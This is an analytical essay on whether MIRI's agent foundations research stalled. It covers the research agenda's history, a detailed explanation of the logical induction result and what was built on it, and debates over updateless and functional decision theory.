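# Did agent foundations research stall before reaching critical mass?

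## Agent foundations research and the claim that it stalled

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research into what an agent is, how it should reason and decide, and when people can trust it to act for them. It began mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, as preparation for artificial intelligence more capable than any human. MIRI made this research its priority in 2013 and parted with the team that did it in June 2024. On one account, the field stalled between those years before reaching critical mass, meaning that too few people ever worked on its problems for progress to sustain itself.

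Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000. According to Malo Bourgon, who became its chief executive in 2023, they at first wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what people now call the alignment problem.

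The alignment problem is how to build a highly capable AI system that reliably pursues goals that are good for people. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), the research agenda that gave the field its name, divided the problem into three challenges. The first is to build an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it is given. The second is to specify beneficial goals. The third is to build an agent that cooperates while its programmers correct it, since early designs will contain mistakes. Most of the agenda concerned the first challenge, because Soares and Fallenstein saw the most questions there that anyone could start on immediately.

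### Why theory came first

Soares and Fallenstein began with the limits of testing. They cited an experiment that used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The algorithm turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio, which amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the seemingly relevant features of the board would never have produced this solution. They argued that a system more intelligent than its designers would have many more such shortcuts available, and that one of them could do catastrophic damage. Good behaviour in tests was therefore not enough, and designers would also need a formal understanding of why the system should behave well outside those tests.

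For Soares and Fallenstein, such an understanding consists of a precise statement of the problem the system is meant to solve and an explanation of why this particular system solves it. The explanation has to wait until the system exists, but researchers can work on the statement decades ahead. Their model was computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised player that searches the tree of possible continuations and works backwards from the outcomes. No computer can build the whole tree, but a programmer who has Shannon's description can say what a practical shortcut approximates, and so has some reason to trust it. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a comparable description of intelligence in general.

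They called this part of the agenda "highly reliable agent designs" and gave it four topics:

- Realistic world-models: how an agent can learn about a world that contains the agent. In the classic formal model of learning, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, the learner stands outside the world it predicts.
- Decision theory: what makes an action the best one available. A deterministic agent will take exactly one action, so it is unclear what "would have happened" had it taken another.
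- Logical uncertainty: uncertainty about statements whose truth logic already settles but which nobody has computed. A reasoner may know exactly which contraption of chutes and levers sits inside a box and still be unable to work out where a ball will drop out.
- Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge: how an agent can reason about a successor smarter than itself. It cannot simply check what the successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter.

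The agenda also covered agents that accept correction and agents that learn human values, which makes six topics in all.

The argument is weakest in its claim that some theory must come before application. Soares and Fallenstein granted that application has come first in many fields, but argued that certain insights must come first where mistakes can cost lives. A commenter on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a discussion of the document on the web forum LessWrong, doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of machine safety before advanced machine capability existed, and thought the two had to evolve together. High stakes make an early theory desirable, but they do not make it possible. If the commenter was right, the field would have produced little whatever its size.

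### Deconfusion

MIRI calls the aim of this research deconfusion. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018), who then led the institute, described it as reaching the point where one can think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. A ten-year-old wonders how eight plus infinity can still be infinity, and what happens if one subtracts infinity from both sides. Soares says the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. A twenty-year-old who has learned the later concepts avoids this confusion without being a better mathematician than they were, because people can pass deconfusion on. Soares makes the same point with physics. Michael Faraday had a mostly correct feel for electromagnetism but could convey it only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes, until James Clerk Maxwell read them and reduced the matter to a few equations.

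By this standard, a result need not be useful to engineers. Soares wrote that machine learning researchers do not use logical induction, MIRI's method of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and that nobody should expect them to. He was excited because MIRI's researchers could now write down a theory of how to assign such probabilities in principle, which they could not do a few years earlier.

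That seems a reasonable way to judge early theory, but it gives outsiders little evidence. Soares conceded that the evidence of deconfusion from MIRI's newer research lay mostly in abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. Outsiders can check whether other people later built on a result much more easily than they can check a researcher's feeling of being less confused.

### Two senses of the name

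The agenda first appeared in December 2014 without "Agent Foundations" in its title. In a July 2016 update to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), MIRI explained that the new title, which included the phrase, would help distinguish this agenda from a second one on machine learning systems.

MIRI's staff have since applied the name to work framed either as in the original agenda, with its emphasis on highly reliable agent design, or as embedded agency, which Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI introduced in 2018. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, smaller than that world and made of the same parts. The problems are mostly the same under both framings. For instance, MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) put logical uncertainty under "embedded world-models". The main addition was subsystem alignment, which concerns processes inside a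 single system that come to pursue different goals. MIRI (2017) had already described that risk in its strategy update. Together the two framings make up agent foundations in the narrow sense, which is MIRI's own programme on logical uncertainty, decision theory, embedded agency and the conditions under which an agent can trust itself and its successors.

In the broad sense, "agent foundations" covers any formal or conceptual work that seeks a basic theory of agency, whoever does it. *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, a dialogue between researchers, uses the term roughly this way. How much this includes is a matter of taste. The essay *We are confused about agency* points to an extensive literature on agency in statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory, nearly all of which developed independently of MIRI.

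People have already misunderstood each other over this. The LessWrong question *What Are Some Alternative Approaches to Understanding Agency/Intelligence?* began by saying that MIRI had apparently given up on its mainline approach to understanding agency. After a MIRI staff member explained what the institute meant by the term, the questioner replied that they had used it broadly and had not meant to suggest that MIRI had abandoned its original research directions.

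Whether agent foundations stalled can also depend on how broadly the term is used. In mid-2024, the programme in the narrow sense was losing the institute that had housed it for eleven years, and its researchers were looking for money. In the broad sense, work was continuing and new money was coming in. That summer ALTER (2024), an Israeli organisation, reported continuing research into infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents that cannot hold an exact model of their world. It also mentioned recent contributions from scholars at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and new funding from ARIA, a British government research agency. An organisation's update to its supporters is evidence only of activity, but that is enough to count against a claim that the field had died. The claim of a stall is strongest in the narrow sense, because the broad sense includes economics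 and game theory and so never had a shortage of people.

### A short chronology

- Early 2013: MIRI (2013) cut back its public outreach and made mathematical research its priority.
- December 2014: MIRI published the agenda by Soares and Fallenstein.
- July 2016: MIRI announced the title "Agent Foundations" for it.
- 2017: MIRI began a set of engineering-heavy research directions, which Bourgon describes as its primary focus until 2020.
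- Autumn 2018: Garrabrant and Demski published *Embedded Agency*, and Soares announced that MIRI would keep most new results private by default.
- December 2020: Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed".
- 2021–2022: MIRI gave smaller-scale support to both lines of research while it looked for better plans.
- 2023: MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research.
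- June 2024: the Agent Foundations team left MIRI.

The December 2020 entry records Soares's judgement that the 2017 programme had largely failed. That programme involved building software to test ideas, and MIRI never published most of it. Soares was not judging agent foundations, and his remark is not evidence that work on logical uncertainty or decision theory had stalled. The dates do show that agent foundations was MIRI's main line of research for only about four years. For the next seven it was one of several, though Soares still called it a major focus in 2018.

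Accounts of the departure differ in tone. MIRI (2024) announced that it and the team would be "parting ways", praised the team's work, and explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had grown pessimistic about significant results arriving in time. Abram Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote that MIRI had eliminated the team and that he had been out of a job for just over a month. In both accounts the team lost its employer, but that alone does not show whether its research had stopped producing results.

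### What the claim says

A stall here means a period of years in which few new results on a field's central problems get used in later work. Results on neighbouring problems do not count, however good, and neither do papers that nobody used. Critical mass is the size at which a field replaces the people who leave, recruits new ones and keeps producing research without depending on a single sponsor. Since critical mass is about people and money rather than results, a field can have it without a stall, or a stall without it.

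MIRI's first year of full-time research shows that a small field could be productive. *2013 in Review* counts five staff at the end of that year, one of them a researcher. MIRI held five workshops, attended by 35 researchers, and the review estimates that it published about as much research progress in 2013 as in the previous twelve years together. That estimate is subjective and somewhat flattering to 2013, because MIRI had not tried to produce public results before, and the review says that Yudkowsky's earlier unpublished work outweighed the whole year's output. Even so, the workshops led to new technical reports on problems that MIRI considered central. The field had clearly not reached critical mass, however, and introducing so many researchers to the problems led to less independent work than the reviewer had hoped.

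A large field can be stuck, as Soares's own example illustrates. Mathematics in 1700 had university chairs, learned academies and journals, and was in no danger of dying out, but it had no coherent arithmetic of infinite quantities until Georg Cantor's work in the late nineteenth century.

Soares drew a stronger lesson from history, that deconfusion regularly comes from small communities. His cases show that a field can make large conceptual advances while very small, but not that this happens regularly. He picked them knowing how they had turned out, and the small groups that got nowhere left no equations to be remembered for.

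The claim that agent foundations stalled before reaching critical mass then comes apart into three premises:

1. Work on the field's central problems stalled.
2. The field never reached critical mass.
3. The lack of critical mass caused the stall.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is also the hardest to establish. Someone can accept the other two and still reject it, because the causation could run the other way. A field that produces few results has little to show recruits and donors, and so stays small. Supporting the third premise would require some reason to think that more researchers, or a second sponsor, would have led to results that the field did not get.

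The rival explanations put the cause elsewhere:

- Hard questions: the problems would have yielded slowly to a field of any size. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, calls this a harder type of research, since those who do it are still working out which mathematical objects to study.
- Early abandonment: MIRI moved its attention and money away while the work was still paying off.
- Badly chosen questions: the problems were the wrong ones for making real AI systems safe, and more people would only have produced more answers to them.

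## Logical induction and what was built on it

The premise that work on the field's central problems stalled is easiest to test on logical uncertainty, because MIRI's researchers published a definite result on it in 2016 and enough time has passed to see what others did with that result.

### Why probability theory is not enough

Someone who has not computed the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi should presumably give a probability of about 10% to the claim that it is a 7, because there are ten possible digits and no reason to favour the 7. They could settle the question just by thinking, whereas they would need a new observation to learn which side is up on a coin that has landed out of sight.

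Ordinary probability theory can handle uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this law to the digit. If the digit is a 7, every true statement implies that it is, including 1 + 1 = 2. The claim that it is a 7 must then be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2, so it is certain. If the digit is not a 7, the claim implies a contradiction, so its probability must be zero. Either way, the probability cannot be 10%. The theory describes a reasoner who has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what they know, a condition philosophers call logical omniscience.

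The statistician I. J. Good recognised the difficulty by 1950. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed relaxing the law until someone has proved the implication, but his proposal doesn't specify what the probability should be until then. In 2013 Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined probabilities with many attractive properties for all logical sentences, but Sawin and Demski showed that same year that no computer program can even approximate them.

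The difficulty is assigning sensible probabilities to sentences before they are proved. A program can easily get everything right eventually by giving every sentence probability zero, searching through all possible proofs, and raising a sentence to one when it finds a proof, but it is useless to anyone who needs a sensible probability sooner.

### The criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues started from an old argument for the laws of probability. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that rational degrees of belief are those that no bookmaker can exploit with a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses the bettor money however things turn out. This standard is too strict for logical questions, because a bookmaker who knows the answer can always win against someone who does not. The 2016 paper keeps the argument but limits the bookmaker's computing power.

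Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. Each logical sentence has a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day n is the probability the reasoner assigns to the sentence that day. A slow deductive process releases theorems over time. By day n, for example, it might have released every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters.

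A trader is a program that produces orders to buy and sell each day, in response to the prices so far. It is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. The trader's holdings have a value under each assignment of "true" and "false" to the sentences, excluding assignments that the released theorems already rule out. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above, meaning that it makes unlimited profit while risking only a limited loss. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it, and Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a logical inductor.

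This way of valuing holdings also rewards a trader that never finds out which sentences are true. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but settle neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for 5 dollars in total. Once the deductive process has released "A or B", the shares are worth at least 10 dollars in every remaining case.

### A worked example

Suppose the market prices each of 100 statements of the form "this distant digit of pi is a 7" at $0.30, and 10 of them turn out to be true. A trader that sells one share of each takes in $30 and pays out $10, for a profit of $20.

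But the trader cannot sell all 100 at once. Before the deductive process has settled any of the digits, nothing rules out that all 100 statements are true. In that case the trader would owe 100 dollars after taking in only 30, a loss of 70. Each unsettled share therefore puts 70 cents at risk, and a trader that may lose at most 7 dollars can have only ten open at a time. It sells ten, waits for the digits, and then sells ten more. If one statement in each ten is true, every round brings in 3 dollars and costs 1, so after ten rounds the trader has made the same 20 dollars, but more slowly. A round with several 7s would leave it less to risk and force smaller trades in the next round.

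A profit of 20 dollars is still not exploitation, because the criterion forbids only unlimited profit. A logical inductor may misprice a million statements. But it cannot keep the price at 0.30 along an endless sequence of digits of which a tenth are 7s, because the trader would then gain an average of 20 cents per statement forever. The price cannot stay well below 0.10 either, since another trader could then profit by buying. If no efficient method can pick out digits that are more likely than the rest to be 7s, the price converges to 0.10. In their proof of the general theorem, Garrabrant and colleagues use a trader even more cautious than this one, which never has more than one unsettled share outstanding.

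### Building the market

Defining a market that no efficient trader can exploit does not show that one exists. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that produces one:

1. List the traders. Each entry pairs a program with a polynomial time limit. If the program has not produced a valid order when its time runs out, it trades nothing that day. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on the list.
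2. Give the traders budgets. A subroutine shrinks any order that could lose more than the trader has left, in any case that the theorems so far do not rule out. A trader that could already have lost its whole budget stops trading.
3. Merge the traders into a single "trading firm". On day n the firm contains the first n traders, each with every possible whole-dollar budget. It divides the trades of trader number k with budget b by 2^(k+b), which keeps the firm's total losses to 2 dollars at most.
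4. Set the day's prices. The algorithm searches for prices at which the firm's combined order gains at most 1/2^n dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. These prices are the probabilities for day n.

In the last step, the prices depend on the orders and the orders depend on the prices. Suitable prices still exist because of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that certain continuous adjustments always leave at least one point where it was. The adjustment here raises the price of whatever the firm would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell, keeping every price between zero and one. At prices that this adjustment leaves unchanged, the firm does not trade a sentence, buys it for a full dollar, or sells it for nothing, so it cannot profit. In the example of the digits, sales at 0.30 push the price down until the seller stops selling. The algorithm then tries one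 list of fractions after another until it finds one close enough to these prices.

For this to work, orders must change continuously with prices. A sentence can be constructed to be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that buys this sentence below 50 cents and sells it otherwise leaves the market without a stable price. If the trader instead has to shift gradually from buying to selling, it does neither at some price in between.

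The proof that the algorithm succeeds is short. The firm's permitted gains are a half, a quarter, an eighth of a dollar and so on, which never add up to more than a dollar, so the firm does not exploit the market. But the firm contains a scaled-down copy of every efficient trader and can lose at most 2 dollars on all the others combined. If any efficient trader made unlimited profit, the firm would too, so none of them does.

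### What the criterion implies

Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from good reasoning under logical uncertainty. They designed the algorithm to have only two, that a computer can run it and that no efficient trader can exploit it, and then proved that ten more follow. This is the best argument that the criterion captures something real about reasoning, much as probability theory is supported by how much follows from avoiding Dutch books.

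Each sentence's price converges over time, and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. The prices of theorems approach one, and those of refutable sentences approach zero. If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its limiting price is strictly between zero and one.

The more remarkable theorems are about prices before proofs are found. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2, even though the axioms cannot prove this in general. For any particular input, one can prove it by running the program, but that may take an enormous time. Because the statements are quick to write down, the price on day n of the statement about input n still approaches one as n grows, however long the proof takes. If the price kept dropping below, say, 0.95, a trader could buy at each drop, wait for the proof, collect the dollar and start again. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this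 to G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones.

Similar arguments show that a logical inductor's prices come to reflect logical relations between statements. If exactly one of three statements must be true, their prices approach a total of one, even while nobody can tell which one is true. The inductor's probabilities are also well calibrated in a limited sense. Among statements priced near 80%, the proportion that are true approaches 80%, if it converges at all.

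A logical inductor can handle sentences about its own market prices. If a sentence is true exactly when its price on day n is below 80 cents, the price converges to 80 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can predict which side of 80 cents it will fall on. In most cases a logical inductor also trusts its own future probabilities, which matters for the problem of self-trust.

One of the seventeen properties, proposed by Haim Gaifman, is that a reasoner should become certain of a true general law as it sees more and more of the law's instances. No computable method can do this and also have consistent beliefs in the limit.

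### Limits

Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It simulates an ever-growing number of traders and finds prices by brute force. They compared it with Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, which no computer can run but which shares its basic idea with many practical methods that combine several predictors' advice.

A deeper problem is that the theorems guarantee only that prices eventually become reasonable, with no useful bound on how long that takes. This is partly unavoidable. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that no computable rule can give, for every theorem and every level of confidence short of certainty, a day after which the theorem's price stays above that level. Such a rule would make it possible to decide whether any given sentence is provable, which no program can do.

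The criterion also does not constrain the prices on any single day. Someone could set every price to zero on day 23, and the market would still be a logical inductor if the other days were unchanged. This matters for the field's original purpose, because a designer who wants to trust a real system needs to know how it reasons after a finite amount of computation, and the theorems do not establish this.

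*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes the related criticism that the theory sets no upper limit on what a reasoner with given resources can do and gives no usable estimate of how much computation a task will take. A theory that supplied both might make some machine learning experiments unnecessary by predicting their results. An upper limit would be especially useful for safety, because designers would know what a system could not work out.

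Finally, a logical inductor does not act or select which problems to work on, so there is no way to direct it to concentrate on, for instance, Goldbach's conjecture. The theory also does not guarantee sensible answers about what would follow if a false statement were true, and MIRI's work on decision theory needed such answers.

### Later work

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) restated the criterion and its main consequences a year later. Work that went beyond the original paper dealt with either the theory of belief or decisions.

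Abram Demski said in a talk that logical induction held a lesson about belief that he wished everyone on LessWrong had absorbed. He thought people could reach much the same insight without logical induction, through the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's "radical probabilism". The written version of the talk, *Radical Probabilism* (2020), sets out the argument. On the usual Bayesian picture, a rational person changes their beliefs only by observing something, becoming certain of it, and adjusting everything else by Bayes' rule. Jeffrey kept the laws of probability for beliefs at any one time but rejected this account of how beliefs change. A logical inductor departs even further from the Bayesian picture, because its probabilities can change when it computes for longer, with no new observation, and at any given time they obey the laws of probability only approximately.

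This work interprets the 2016 result without extending its mathematics. It also seems to have had a limited audience. In *Radical Probabilism*, Demski says that readers liked his earlier post on the practical lessons of logical induction, but he doubted that many had taken the point.

The other direction addressed the missing account of action. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) developed a theory of rational choice that does not assume logical omniscience. Another reason they dropped the assumption is that it leads to contradictions when an agent's surroundings contain a description of the agent, as in games, where the other players try to predict what the agent will do.

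Their theory has hypotheses where logical induction has traders. Roughly, a hypothesis recommends choices and promises a reward for following them. A rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often, and follow those that keep their promises of high reward. For example, an agent might choose each day between a sure 40 cents and a ticket that pays a dollar if some distant digit of pi is even. If the digits behave as they appear to, a hypothesis that recommends the ticket and promises 50 cents will keep its promise on average, but one that promises 90 cents will not. The agent can therefore learn to take the ticket even if it can never compute the digit in time. Oesterheld and colleagues also proved a folk theorem for such agents, which in game theory is a result about the range of outcomes that players can settle into.

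This paper looks like a real continuation of the 2016 paper, because its new theorems fill part of a gap that the earlier paper acknowledged. Two of its three authors were at Carnegie Mellon University, so the work had also spread beyond MIRI. But the paper still idealises heavily, since testing every hypothesis infinitely often is no more practical than simulating every trader.

Researchers were still citing logical induction in 2026. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, mentions it when discussing programs that cooperate only if they can prove something about each other. Such a program either finds the proof within its budget or fails to, and logical induction offers probabilities for the cases in between. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) also cites the 2016 paper, along with three papers from 2015 and 2016 co-written by Jessica Taylor, who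 also co-wrote *Logical Induction*. These citations show only that the result still has readers. Philosophers are still working on the wider problem too. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026), on the limits of computable inductive logics, cites Gaifman, Hacking and other writers whom Garrabrant and colleagues had discussed ten years earlier.

### Finished, stalled or moved elsewhere

Whether agent foundations research stalled depends on the research question. Logical induction answered many of the 2014 agenda's questions about logical uncertainty, and an introduction written ten years later still presented it as one answer. Work on this topic was mostly finished, so it would be odd to count the quiet afterwards as a failure.

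By contrast, published progress on the paper's own open questions is hard to find. Garrabrant and colleagues asked how running time trades off against the speed of convergence, and how a reasoner might focus on the sentences that matter for a decision. They also proposed an experiment that would use standard machine learning methods to find approximate prices for a narrow subject and a collection of very simple traders, then check whether the result respects logical patterns in practice. Research on logical uncertainty itself therefore nearly stalled after 2016, while the most substantial later work turned to decisions.

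More people might have helped especially with the experiment, which needed programmers and computing time more than a new idea. But the experiment was not MIRI's goal, because Soares valued logical induction as deconfusion, not as a tool for engineers.

Five people wrote the paper with the main result, and they thanked thirteen others by name for comments and discussion, as well as the attendees of a MIRI summer programme and three informal study groups. Even counting everyone they thanked, this group was tiny by the standards of an academic discipline, but it was large enough to make progress on a problem that Good had raised in 1950.

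## Decision theory for agents that can be predicted

Logical induction leaves open how an agent should act. MIRI's work on that question focused on agents whose choices others can predict. Programs can be predicted more often than people can, because anyone with a copy of a program can run it and see what it does.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

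### Two standard answers

An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) picks the act that would be the best news about the outcome. It treats its own choice as evidence of what the predictor did:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

It therefore takes one box.

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) considers only what its act causes, and nothing it does now can change what is in the box. If the box is full with probability p, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is, so the agent takes both. But a predictor can foresee this reasoning and leave the box empty, so CDT agents usually get only $1,000. Defenders of CDT answer that the problem rewards irrational people.

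EDT also has difficulty with the smoking lesion problem, in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. An EDT agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, although giving up smoking doesn't prevent cancer. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that nobody could consistently take one box in Newcomb's problem and also smoke. In both problems, whether the agent gets the much better outcome depends on something it can no longer affect.

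Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, concede that the smoking problem is badly confused and prefer another case. An honest predictor learns whether a house has termites, which would cost the owner $1,000,000. The predictor sends the owner a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of two things is true: the house is clean and the owner will pay, or it has termites and the owner will not pay. An EDT agent that receives the letter pays, because paying would mean that the house is clean. But paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites, so the agent has lost $1,000 when the house would have been clean anyway.

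### Choosing the output of a program

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asked the reader to take the position of a decision algorithm, S. Its input X contains all its memories and observations, and it must return some output Y. Its programmer has given it a list of programs that might describe the universe, and a utility function over the ways those programs could run. On receiving X, the algorithm works as follows:

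1. It looks through the programs for every place where its output on X makes a difference. These include other subroutines that always return the same output as S.
2. For each possible output Y, it estimates how the programs would run if S returned Y on X.
3. It returns the output with the highest expected utility.

The algorithm never updates its probabilities on X. It can ignore any program that its output on X does not affect, but it does not rule programs out because of what it has seen. This idea became known as updateless decision theory (UDT).

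In 2010 Dai corrected the procedure so that the agent chooses a whole policy, which maps every possible input to an output. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) gives the value of a policy f as EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E). The sum runs over every way E that the programs might run, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f, and U(E) is the utility of E. The agent finds the best policy once and then applies it to whatever input arrives.

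Functional decision theory (FDT) starts from CDT. It uses an operation from Judea Pearl's work on causation, written "do", which sets one variable by hand, recomputes everything that depends on it, and leaves the rest alone. If V is the payoff and x is what the agent has observed, the three theories choose the act a that maximises these expected values:

- EDT: E(V | x, act = a).
- CDT: E(V | x, do(act = a)).
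- FDT: E(V | do(the agent's decision function outputs a on input x)).

A CDT agent therefore considers changing its physical act, while an FDT agent considers changing the output of the function it computes. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither causes the other's answer. Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between them subjunctive dependence. An accurate prediction of the agent's decision is linked to that decision in the same way. When an FDT agent supposes that its function outputs "one box", it also supposes that the predictor probably foresaw this, so one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000, against $11,000 for two-boxing. The lesion and the termites do not depend on the function's output, so the agent smokes and refuses to pay when it receives the letter.

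### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov introduced a harder case in March 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, she pays the agent $10,000 if she predicts that it would have handed over the $100 on heads. The question is whether the agent should pay once the coin has landed heads.

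CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay, because once the coin has landed heads, paying gains them nothing. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that before the toss, both would have seen the value of agreeing to pay. Dai wrote the problem as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. If the predictor is always right, an agent that pays ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses ends with $100 either way. A UDT agent therefore pays, even after seeing heads.

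Yudkowsky and Soares do not discuss this case, but their rule gives the same answer. For an FDT agent, seeing heads only determines which output it should consider changing, namely its output on "heads". The prediction on tails also depends on that output, so the agent still takes the $10,000 into account.

The FDT equation, like Dai's first version of UDT, selects an output for one input at a time, while corrected UDT selects a policy covering every input. This makes no difference in counterfactual mugging, where only "heads" calls for a choice. It would matter if one copy of an agent saw the number 1, another saw 2, and they won a prize only by pressing different buttons. An agent that considers only its response to 1 has to guess what its copy does on seeing 2, whereas the policy "left on 1, right on 2" specifies what both copies do. Yudkowsky and Soares say in their notes that they also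 prefer to choose policies and left this out to keep the paper simple, so the two theories are closer than their equations suggest.

### Logical counterfactuals

Both theories lack a sensible account of logical counterfactuals, meaning what would be different if the agent's algorithm gave another output. A fixed program with a fixed input has only one mathematically possible output. To compare its options, the agent has to suppose that the program returns something else, which is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 equaling 3159. In ordinary logic, a contradiction implies everything, so the supposition "my algorithm takes both boxes" could imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it is full.

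Dai assumed that the agent had a "mathematical intuition subroutine" for this and left its workings open. Yudkowsky and Soares require someone to supply a graph showing what depends on the function's output. Pearl had explained how to infer a causal graph from observation and experiment, but nobody had done the same for logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares called this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. Even in their simplest example, the FDT agent takes one box only after someone has drawn the arrow from its decision function to the prediction.

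Logical induction only partly helped. In comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Abram Demski wrote that logical induction had so far produced only a kind of conditional probability, closer in spirit to EDT. Agents that reason from proofs about their own actions face a different difficulty, the five-and-ten problem, in which they can take the smaller of two sums.

### Objections and replies

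The decision theorist Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, for reasons he explains in *On Functional Decision Theory*. The editors rejected the paper. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an agent should refuse to pay certain blackmailers, even after receiving the blackmail letter. In their example, paying costs $1,000 and exposure costs $1,000,000. If the blackmailer wrongly expects 0.09% of refusers to pay, and so blackmails them, refusers lose $900 on average, which is less than the cost of paying. Schwarz calls such advice "insane" because the agent is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

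He also disputes the claim that FDT agents do better. Blackmailers target FDT agents less often, but once a blackmail letter has arrived, the CDT agent does better by paying. In another of his cases, a man knows that having a child would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "no child", the man would probably not exist. An FDT agent who values existing therefore has the child and is miserable, while a CDT agent avoids that misery by not having the child.

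A commenter replied that with perfect prediction, the situations in which FDT does worse cannot arise, and that with imperfect prediction they are rarer than those in which it does better. Schwarz answered that he had meant imperfect prediction. He agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he thought a theory should be tested on a wide range of problems, however they came about. In the case of the child, he saw no statistical sense in which FDT agents do better.

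*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) offers a starker case. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times has left a note saying that she predicted the agent would take Right, and so put the bomb in Left. Under FDT the agent takes Left, because if its algorithm's output were Left, the predictor would almost certainly have left that box empty. MacAskill objects that when an agent knows what each act will bring, it should choose the act with the better result.

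Demski answered that one should judge the choice by the probabilities before the prediction. He compared the complaint to that of a gambler who loses a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour and then calls the bet foolish. On this view, a policy of taking Left saves $100 almost every time, so it is better unless burning to death is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. The reply is consistent, but it is convincing only to someone who already agrees that policies matter more than the act at hand.

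Another commenter thought a version of MacAskill's argument did work against UDT for people. If the predictor's simulation also saw a bomb, an agent who sees the bomb cannot tell whether it is real or simulated. A selfish agent would reason that its choice hardly matters if it is simulated, and take Right in case it is real. A UDT agent cannot be selfish in this way, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world without singling out any person in them as "me". The commenter thought this mattered less for AI, since designers don't need to give an AI selfish values.

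MacAskill's other objections concern the missing definition. He describes a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would omit it. Whether the two run the same algorithm depends on what the sign means in that country. If such questions have no definite answer, there is also no fact about whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm. A predictor might also rely only on the fact that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. FDT agents would then presumably take both boxes, although the usual argument for taking one seems just as strong.

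Demski was not sure that anyone should take one box against such a weak predictor. He accepted that the lack of an account of logical counterfactuals was a serious difficulty, but argued that other theories also face it, since a physical agent may be able to prove what it will do. Even if Demski is right, FDT still lacks the definition it needs. Schwarz knew of no good models for supposing something impossible. He also asked whether FDT's outputs in other problems would change if its output in one problem were different.

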